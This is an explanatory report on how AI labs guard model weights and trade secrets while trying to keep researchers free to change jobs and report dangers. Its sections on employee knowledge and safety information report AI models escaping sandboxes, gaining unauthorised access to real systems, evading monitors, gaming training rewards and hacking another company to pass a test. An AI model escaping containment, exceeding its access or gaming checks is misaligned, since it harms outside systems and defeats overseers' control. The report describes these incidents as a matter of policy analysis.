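# Protecting AI model weights and trade secrets while keeping researchers free to move and to report dangers

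## What do AI labs need to keep secret, and what do outsiders need to know?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable AI models. These companies, known as labs, keep most of their work confidential. They limit what employees can see, monitor how they use company systems, and require them to sign confidentiality agreements, mainly to stop rivals and foreign governments from stealing the technology. But the same restrictions make it harder for employees to move to another lab, or to tell someone outside when they think a model is dangerous. Both the protection and the burden on employees depend on what information the lab is keeping secret.

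A lab's confidential information falls into four kinds. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to build or train a model. Safety information means facts about a model's dangers, such as test results, incidents and broken commitments. Management conduct is what executives know, decide and say in private about those dangers.

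| Kind | Size | Who can carry it out of the lab | Who suffers if it leaks | Who suffers if it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Terabytes | Someone who can reach the servers and move a very large file | The lab, its investors, and anyone a misused copy could hurt | Outside researchers who want to study the model directly |
| Algorithmic secrets | A sentence, up to tens of thousands of lines of code | Anyone who understands them, in memory | The lab; the public too, if the technique makes a dangerous ability cheap | Other labs and scientists; the public too, if the technique makes models safer |
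| Safety information | Often one sentence or one number | Anyone who saw the test or the incident | The lab's reputation; the public too, if the details show how to repeat an attack | Users, regulators and bystanders |
| Conduct of management | A remark, an email, a decision | Anyone who was in the room | Executives and shareholders | Investors, regulators, staff and the public |

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

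A trained model is stored as a file. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, estimated that the weights of the leading models then took up terabytes, and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The sums at stake have grown a great deal since. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus for investors.

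A thief avoids nearly all of that expense. A rival needs chips, training data and know-how to reproduce the weights, but a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). After a theft, the lab can no longer monitor what the model does or for whom. The built-in safeguards don't last long either. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting datacentres, pointed out that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety fine-tuning, the extra training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. By early 2024, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

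Model weights are easier to protect because the files are so large. Moving terabytes takes time and leaves traces. Few employees need to read the whole file, so a lab can let them use the model through interfaces that resist copying. Someone reporting a danger doesn't need to hand over the weights either.

Algorithmic secrets are much harder to keep. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines them as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as new architectures, ways of cleaning training data, methods for improving a model after its main training run, and tricks for running it more cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into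 a few sentences and can be just as valuable. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is a compact idea, and experts at the study's workshop thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Stolen weights give the thief a working product immediately, whereas a stolen technique is valuable only to an organisation with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Such an organisation can then use the technique in every model it builds afterwards. An algorithmic secret therefore does the most commercial damage in the hands of well-funded rival labs, which are also the most likely next employers of the researchers who know it.

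It is less clear whether the public loses when such a secret spreads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the question highly contested and take no side. They warn that some techniques could help non-experts towards dangerous capabilities, and that cheap methods for improving a finished model would let small teams strengthen models that are already public. But a trade secret can also be a safety practice. One of their examples of a valuable secret is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Anyone who had obtained it before publication could have made any language model more useful and better aligned with its makers' intentions. If its inventors had kept it secret, other labs' models would presumably have stayed harder to control for longer.

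### Safety information and the conduct of management

Most safety information is of no use to a thief. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 (the document a lab publishes about a model's tests) reports that the model tried to escape a sandbox, a sealed testing environment, in 1.5% of runs in experiments designed so that the task could not be solved without escaping. A regulator or customer learns a good deal from that figure without a competitor learning anything about how to train a model. OpenAI likewise did not have to publish any code when it announced in August 2026 that it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

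There are important exceptions. An exact account of how a model evaded its monitor could help someone else do the same. A danger may also come from the training method. Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at gaming those rewards. An employee who believes that a particular reward scheme is teaching a model to deceive can hardly explain this to a regulator without describing the scheme, which the lab will regard as an algorithmic secret. The log or memo that supports a warning may also have valuable technical detail on the same page.

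Information about management's conduct has the weakest link to theft, because nobody could build a model from it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). According to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), the company's prospectus does warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though Mowshowitz thinks the document plays the danger down quite a lot. The complaint is therefore about candour and emphasis. The better argument for confidentiality is that managers will stop speaking frankly in meetings, including about risk, if they expect to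 read their words in the newspaper.

### Why employees are often the only people who know

Outsiders cannot test the models that a lab has not released, and these are its strongest. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the labs can safely release their most powerful internal models, which have proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge said they feared that executives would put profits above safety.

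The sources are anonymous, Mills gives no number for "many", and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, two dozen is a large number for a story of this kind, and neither company disputed the account in the replies that Mills quoted. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) had already described similar concerns among lab workers, based on a report that the US government commissioned.

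Outsiders also get information from the labs themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a "Model 2" that staff used heavily and the company had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic has also commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine how its models behave.

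All of this reached the public because a lab decided to publish or to let somebody in. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed guardrails, escaped sandboxes or tried to get around monitors. Many were not yet public. The number should be read with care, because the labs run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, provoke some of the misbehaviour deliberately, and know of no real-world harm from most of it. But outsiders can't tell which of the unpublished episodes were trivial, though the people who ran the tests can. Victims may also find out, but by then it is too late to warn them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the most severe incident as one in which hundreds of AI agents working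 together hacked Hugging Face, an outside AI company, to do better on a cybersecurity test.

### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

One reason for secrecy is that nobody can undo a leak. A lab can reverse a bad decision about its own model by withdrawing the model or adding a safeguard, but it can't control a copy on somebody else's computers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, made the national-security argument in Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays. He predicted that within a few years AI labs' secrets would be among the most important the United States has, and argued that all the money and talent invested in AI would be wasted if China could steal those secrets.

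A lab also cannot sensibly leave each employee to decide what to disclose, because a secret would then be only as safe as the judgement of the least careful person who holds it. Even well-meaning researchers can give secrets away. They work in a culture of open discussion, which foreign agents exploit by asking friendly questions at conferences, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not recognise that something they know is proprietary. People who care mostly about safety also have a reason to want secrecy. Marks, another researcher who spoke out in the week of Coxon's resignation, said that companies keep building partly for fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Fortune (2026) reported. A leak that helps those competitors catch up makes it harder for a cautious lab to slow down.

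The case for disclosure is that the regulators, investors and auditors who are supposed to oversee a lab work largely from what it shows them. A lab that finds a danger in its own model may lose a great deal of money by admitting it, and outsiders cannot tell an omitted test result from a test that found nothing. Insiders can, but if they cannot speak, nobody checks the lab's account. They also need to be free to leave, because someone who could not find other work in the field is in a poor position to object. Leaving can be expensive even without a legal bar. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep). Coxon cited this as evidence that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which is fair, though the same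 report mentions that he still has a stake in OpenAI, its chief rival.

Irreversibility is a reason for disclosure as well as for secrecy. A model that breaks into other people's systems can do lasting damage before its release, so outside testing after release would come too late. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their makers would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety schemes would then stop working. If that is right, an employee's warning may be useful only for a short time.

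The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure both support protecting whistleblowers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade defences on five levels, according to whether they can stop attackers ranging from amateur thieves to the most capable states, and list whistleblower protection as a security measure from the second level upwards. Staff who fear reprisal will not report a colleague who is copying files or a manager who ignores the access rules. But this protection covers reports of security problems, which is much narrower than a right to tell a regulator or the public that a model is dangerous.

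### Where the two aims might conflict

How far secrecy and openness conflict may depend on the kind of information. There seems to be little conflict over the contents of model weights, since a warning doesn't have to include a copy of the model. Algorithmic secrets look like the hard case for job mobility, because researchers can't leave behind what they know when they change jobs. Evidence is needed on how much of that knowledge is secret and how much is ordinary skill. For safety information, much depends on who receives it. A technical detail that would be reckless to publish in a newspaper may be harmless to share with an official who is bound to protect it. Labs would have to show that security gives them any reason to keep management's conduct secret.

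In practice, restrictions seldom separate these four kinds of information. A single confidentiality agreement can cover them all. Software that detects a thief copying source code will also detect an employee copying test results for a regulator. Compartmentalisation, which gives staff access only to the projects they work on, limits what a spy can steal, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice that something has gone wrong.

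## How do labs guard weights and secrets against their own staff?

Labs guard against their own employees with mostly the same tools they use against hackers, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account can do whatever that employee could. The usual reference for these tools, RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security officials, security staff at AI companies and two specialists in insider threats (the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or damages what they can reach). It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and finds that attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. In some of these methods, a spy bribes or blackmails an employee, or applies for a job at the lab.

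### Five levels of security

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, from hobbyists to the most capable states. It then defined five security levels, each setting out what a lab would need to stop the corresponding class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers a lab should be able to stop | Examples of what the level adds against insiders |
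|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try targets at random | Staff get only the access they need; a log shows who used sensitive systems |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers and off personal devices; the lab tracks every copy |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by more than one person, an insider threat programme |
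| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, a ban on unauthorised devices, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights, supervised access for everyone |

RAND did not design security level 2 to stop insiders, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level. From level 3 upwards, a lab has to assume that the attacker may already work there. It also needs independent layers of defence in case one fails, with two layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. In 2024, RAND thought no lab could yet reach level 5.

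The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and about how serious the insider threat is. They disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against everybody, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a leading state. The most controversial measures were those likely to damage productivity, collaboration and a lab's culture.

Labs do not disclose which level they have reached. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on level 5 security, estimated that most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few advanced ones perhaps starting level 4 and some much further behind. If that was right, most labs were only starting to build serious defences against their own staff. They have probably progressed since, but it is hard to tell how far. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic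 (2026) said the two companies had tightened security around their most capable models, but gave no details that would let an outsider grade them.

### Controls on the weights

RAND recommends keeping all copies of a lab's weights on a small number of monitored systems, because a lab has to know where its weights are before it can protect them. It treats this as a precondition for most other controls. In 2025, Thiergart said that some developers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops.

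The next step is to reduce the number of people who can access the copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Restricting access mainly hinders researchers who need to study or modify a model's internals rather than just send it questions. Copy-resistant interfaces ease this trade-off between security and research, but somebody has to maintain them, and a few people will always have deeper access.

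Two-person approval is meant for those few. Nobody can open or move the weights until a colleague agrees, which stops a lone thief or a hacker who controls only one account. The rule does not help if the two people collude, or if the approver agrees to everything without looking. Its strict form is also slow, because a colleague has to read the code and commands each time a researcher wants to do something unusual with the weights.

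Labs can also limit how fast data leaves their systems. Anthropic introduced such limits, called egress bandwidth controls, in May 2025. Because model weights are so large, stealing them requires an unusually large transfer, which security systems can block. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken through most other defences would struggle to finish the transfer before someone noticed.

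The arithmetic is simple. Take a model with 500 billion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights, and allow two bytes for each:

500,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes, or one terabyte.

A terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a connection of ten gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second. If a lab caps outgoing traffic at 100 kilobytes a second, the same transfer takes about 116 days, which gives the security team much longer to spot it. But a ten-kilobyte memo explaining a new training method still gets through in a tenth of a second.

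A cap on outbound data also limits how many people a model can serve, because its answers count towards the cap. At about six bytes a word, 100 kilobytes a second is enough for roughly 17,000 words. If each user receives 50 words a second, the system can serve about 330 people at once. That would be enough for a research team, but a company with millions of customers would have to spread them over many servers and cap each one separately. RAND's experts had a heated debate about output limits too. Some thought the limits would be very effective and barely affect legitimate users, while others thought they would be ineffective and do severe harm. Anthropic described its own controls as preliminary, but said that building them was useful in itself because it forced the company to work out how data was flowing out of its systems.

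A stricter measure is to disconnect the machines. At level 5, RAND would keep all weights except the copies that serve customers on a network with no outside connection, and would prevent even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. A remote thief then has no way into that network. An employee in the room is still a risk, so RAND adds device inspections and supervision. Researchers lose their online tools, and the lab may lose much of its business. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could keep running models for users at level 5.

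These controls make work slower and more annoying, but labs can guard weights quite strictly while barely restricting what employees can say or where they can work next. Someone who has only used the weights through an interface can join a rival without taking a copy, and employees don't need a copy to warn a regulator.

They cannot do the same for algorithmic secrets. Employees carry these in their heads, and many more people need to know them, as RAND notes of a model's architecture. Written secrets can leak too. Thiergart described an engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design from Google, a company with a good reputation for security. A data cap sized for terabytes would not have blocked them. To protect such knowledge, a lab has to control who learns it and what those people do afterwards, so the restrictions fall on employees.

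### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

Even for weights, labs may decide that stopping their own staff is too difficult for now. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities, includes a set of protections called ASL-3. The company first applied them when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model needed them but could not rule it out, mainly because somebody might use the model to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The security part had more than 100 controls, including two-person approval, the data limits and a list of the only programs allowed to run on company machines. In its full report on the standard, Anthropic described these controls as protection against non-state attackers.

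On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote to narrow what the standard promised. Until then, the standard had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The amendment excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered the people best placed to steal the model, though it still covered employees without such access.

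Anthropic called this a minor revision. Critics thought it might be a major one, because nobody outside the company knew how many employees could request access. They also pointed out that hackers commonly break in by taking over an insider's account, so a lab that cannot stop its insiders may not be able to stop organised criminals either. They suspected that Anthropic had changed the rule because it could not meet the old one in time.

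An Anthropic employee later defended the exclusion in a related argument about cloud companies. The employee wrote that people with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and that the company has its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small. The employee added that the main worry at that level of capability was individuals and small terrorist groups, who were unlikely to have anyone inside. This reading seemed to extend the exclusion to staff of the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. One critic estimated that it would then cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that outside readers had assumed. The employee agreed to press for clearer wording.

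The suspicion about timing is unproven, and one of the critics acknowledged that Anthropic may have met the older standard through temporary measures. The point about hackers is harder to dismiss, because RAND makes it too. RAND puts criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees in the same class, and expects measures against insiders to also work against outsiders posing as insiders. Anthropic listed "more sophisticated insider threats" among the problems it still had to work on.

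The change also makes it harder for employees to hold the company to its word. If the company has promised to stop insiders, an engineer with good access who finds that they could steal the weights has a specific complaint to take to management or a regulator. Once the company excludes people with access from the promise, the same finding is no longer evidence of a broken commitment.

### Controls on what employees know

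Compartmentalisation is the main control on algorithmic secrets. OpenAI made its version stricter in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. Employees could access only the projects they were cleared for, a practice known internally as "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The company also introduced biometric access checks, tightened entry to its datacentres, and kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved an internet connection.

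The changes followed accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to build its own through distillation, training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Compartmentalisation would do little against distillation, which requires only the answers that customers already receive. The measures make more sense against spies and leaks, and US officials had been warning of industrial espionage, particularly from China. OpenAI said it was investing in security generally and not reacting to a particular incident.

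Compartmentalisation limits a spy, or an employee who later leaves for a rival, to the secrets of their own project. But employees who leave still remember what they legitimately learned. Compartmentalisation also slows research, because researchers in this field get many of their ideas from one another, and a team may spend weeks on a problem that another team has already solved. Thiergart wants labs to reach the highest security level, but she thinks the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would reduce their productivity too much.

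Activity logging is cheaper. A log lets investigators reconstruct who opened a file, and software can raise an alert when somebody's behaviour changes, but logging does not stop anybody from opening the file. RAND asks for a basic access log at level 1. By level 3, it expects people as well as software to watch sensitive interactions, and it wants employees to know that the lab monitors what they do with the weights, presumably as a deterrent. Logging is much less useful against someone who learns a secret through their normal work, since their record looks normal. It takes little of researchers' time, though it may make them feel that their employer distrusts them.

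### How the same controls affect people who notice a danger

Secrecy between teams can hide a danger that would be obvious to anyone who knew what each team knows. Suppose one team finds that a model sometimes disables its monitor during tests, and another team is about to give that model access to customers' computers. Neither fact alone is alarming enough to stop a project, but an employee who knew both would probably object. Under strict compartmentalisation, senior managers may be the only people who know both, and they may also be the ones who want to launch. A lab can reduce the problem by admitting safety staff to every project, but those staff would then know nearly everything, which compartmentalisation is meant to prevent.

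Logging creates a different problem, because it can identify an anonymous source. Suppose a newspaper quotes an internal memo about a failed safety test. If all 3,000 employees could open the memo and the lab kept no records, the lab would learn almost nothing about the source from the quotation. If only 40 could open it, and the log shows that nine did so in the week before the article, the lab has a short list of suspects. It can draw up the same list after a report to a regulator, even one that is anonymous and protected by law.

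The danger to whistleblowers depends on what the lab logs. RAND mainly calls for monitoring the weights, which a whistleblower doesn't need to access. A lab could log every interaction with the weights in detail while keeping little or no record of who reads test results and safety memos. This would make leaked techniques somewhat harder to trace, since techniques are often written up in the same kinds of document.

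Security arrangements can themselves become something that employees may not discuss. At level 4, RAND recommends treating details of the system that protects the weights as sensitive, and putting leak prevention ahead of other organisational goals. This is because a public list of a lab's weaknesses would help a thief. But an employee who thinks the protection is bad then needs somebody who is authorised to hear about it. From level 3, RAND includes a programme for reporting security risks, but it is run inside the company, so an employee whose complaint is that management ignores security may find it of little use.

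### Aschenbrenner's case for much stricter secrecy

In Situational Awareness, a series of essays published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that labs were not nearly secretive enough. He described an industry in which thousands of people had access to important secrets, with little vetting and little separation between projects. OpenAI had dismissed him a couple of months earlier, citing a leak.

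Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets mattered even more than weights at the time. Researchers were working out the techniques that would lead to AI systems as capable as people, and a rival who stole these could gain as much as from having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. Good security takes years to build, so labs that waited until their models were obviously dangerous would be too late. He also argued on safety grounds that American labs can safely slow down at a critical moment only if China has not stolen their lead.

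He accepted that security slows research, and argued that labs would not choose it by themselves because a lab that becomes 10% slower loses ground to its competitors. If every American lab accepts the same delay, none loses ground to another, and the country keeps most of its progress to itself instead of sharing all of it with China. He therefore wanted the government involved. He thought that to withstand a determined state, labs would eventually need isolated datacentres guarded like military bases, offices built for handling secret information, security clearances (a difficult demand in a field with so many foreign researchers), constant monitoring, strict separation of projects, and much less freedom for staff to leave.

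Thiergart agrees with a good deal of this. She also worries about China, and adds that security would matter even if China caught up, because each side would then have a strong incentive to sabotage the other. But she rejects several of the methods, arguing that government clearances take too long for the AI industry and that engineers would refuse to move to the desert to work next to a datacentre. She would adapt government practice where possible and invent something new where it doesn't fit. The main disagreement is about how much strict secrecy would hinder labs. Aschenbrenner's case is persuasive if it makes them 10% slower, and much weaker if it is "prohibitive", as Thiergart said of extreme compartmentalisation. The disagreement remains unsettled because Aschenbrenner's 10% is an illustration and Thiergart's view is a judgement.

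Aschenbrenner rejected the objection that ideas can't be kept secret, pointing to trading firms such as Jane Street, which stay profitable for years on strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. These firms show that secrecy about ideas can work, but not that it works without legal pressure on people who leave. In 2024 Jane Street sued a rival, Millennium, alleging that two former traders had taken a valuable strategy there, and the companies later settled.

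His safety argument also has a gap. A lead makes the public safer only if labs use it to slow down, and the secrecy he proposes would make it harder for outsiders to check whether they had.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Labs recently had to handle a compact and dangerous secret. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government about their progress in private talks that had gone on since the summer. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked the labs to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.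 Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal and use the results.

The public learned of the findings in stages. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications for the United States, called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the new US standards for these methods. The NSA referred to private disclosures from AI companies. On the same day, it and other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat." Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in their joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings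 and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

The companies told the government about the weaknesses first, then told the public that they exist and what to do about them, but kept the method within a restricted group. A whistleblower with technical evidence would also need a way to report a danger without revealing the details. The secrecy was partly responsible for the week's confusion, because independent experts could not check a threat they were not allowed to see.

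VandeHei writes that the secret held for months, which somewhat supports Aschenbrenner's view that organisations can protect an idea if they try. But outsiders can observe only that it did not reach the press, and a foreign intelligence service that had stolen the findings would not have announced the theft.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to any attempt to slow the research. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she supports careful disclosure and says that defenders may need time to prepare before details come out, but she distinguishes delaying publication from delaying discovery. She argues that cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within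 one country or a handful of labs. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The two labs still cited her article in their defence, and their experience supports her point about containment, because the two competitors found such weaknesses independently within months of each other.

If others are likely to make the same discovery, restricting access mainly gives defenders time, and here they know how to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027. As other organisations follow, the secret will become less dangerous and there will be less reason to keep it. A better training method has no set end date. It stays valuable until rivals discover it or something better replaces it, and in the meantime the researchers who know it will change jobs.

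## Can staff be vetted for espionage without singling out foreigners?

Personnel vetting helps an employer decide whom to trust with sensitive work, whereas compartmentalisation limits what employees can reach and logging records what they access. Before hiring, a lab can confirm applicants' identities, check their past jobs, and ask about money from foreign governments. After hiring, it can repeat the checks and look for changes, such as sudden debts or an undeclared second employer. It can keep anyone whose checks raise concerns off the most sensitive projects without dismissing them.

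### What the labs do

Google and OpenAI had begun to screen applicants and staff more closely by June 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. OpenAI tightened its vetting again in 2025, in the same overhaul that introduced "tenting" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*, 2025). Constantin reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) that Anthropic now describes its vetting as strict and has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff.

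The labs are spending more on counterintelligence. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites workforce data showing that Anthropic hired nine people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Some of these people presumably deal with outside threats, so the numbers are only a rough guide to how much vetting the labs do. The labs have said little about their vetting criteria or how many people they turn away.

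In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies to ask how many Chinese nationals they employed, how many of these could access model weights, and which jobs were closed to them (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). A month earlier, in court papers about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the department's chief technology officer had cited the company's reliance on staff with ties to China, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

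### The evidence that states target lab employees

The senators' letter cites an April 2025 report that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, and that Chinese authorities pressure those working on frontier AI abroad. People with family or money in mainland China are especially exposed. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs, and that states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined. A jury has convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI secrets.

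In the most detailed recent case, which is still open, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. It was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, and had been there for about two days, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, but not with espionage.

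Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in Saudi Arabia (ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). A job offer from someone's home country could lead to a request to spy, but is not itself evidence of one. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. On 24 November a judge granted him bail of $1 million, saying that "there is no spy story that we're talking about right now" (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, citing his extensive contacts with Saudi officials, and a hearing was set for 3 December (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI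 Spy*). Prosecutors have so far published much more about the recorder than about whom, if anyone, it was for.

Spies also approach citizens, whom a check on foreign employees would miss.

These cases strongly suggest that states take an interest in lab employees. They provide little evidence about how often states succeed, or whether foreign employees are more likely than citizens to help them. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence, but it may also be incomplete. Former officials told Congress in July 2026 that those agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

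### What US law forbids and requires

Two federal laws restrict the use of nationality in hiring. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars all but the smallest employers from rejecting people because of their citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, but not workers on temporary visas. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by national origin, meaning the country or ethnic group a person comes from, and it covers visa holders too. Both laws make exceptions for jobs that the government restricts on security grounds, but not for a lab's own worries about spies. A lab that rejected every applicant born in China would therefore be breaking the law.

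Export law, by contrast, requires a lab to consider nationality. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Suppose a lab asks a Chinese engineer on a work visa to test whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon. If the model's answers contain controlled technology, the lab may need a licence before the engineer reads them.

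Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains how licensing works in practice. Each application covers one person, who must stay off the controlled work until the government decides. Exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Military technical data falls under separate rules, and US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to work with it. A lab may not know which kind of information a model will produce in weapons-related tests, so it may have to exclude some people from them. Most other work at a lab needs no such licence.

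Employers sometimes get into trouble by applying the export rules too broadly. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are not "foreign persons" under those rules, so the rules give a company no reason to hire only citizens. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents during its export checks. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alfozan had a green card. The export rule on sharing technology with foreign persons, known as the deemed-export rule, would therefore not have limited what OpenAI could show him.

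The government can also restrict access to a particular model by nationality. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specific details, and the company understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. No one had accused its foreign staff of anything. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, but Just Security notes that the threat remains for future models. It also cites a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees of all US labs from frontier models, until the industry objected.

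### How many leading researchers come from abroad

A rule against foreigners would affect a large part of the field. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans with foreign degrees, so a citizenship rule would exclude fewer people. Just Security also cites MacroPolo, a think tank that tracks AI talent, which found that 38% of researchers publishing at leading conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

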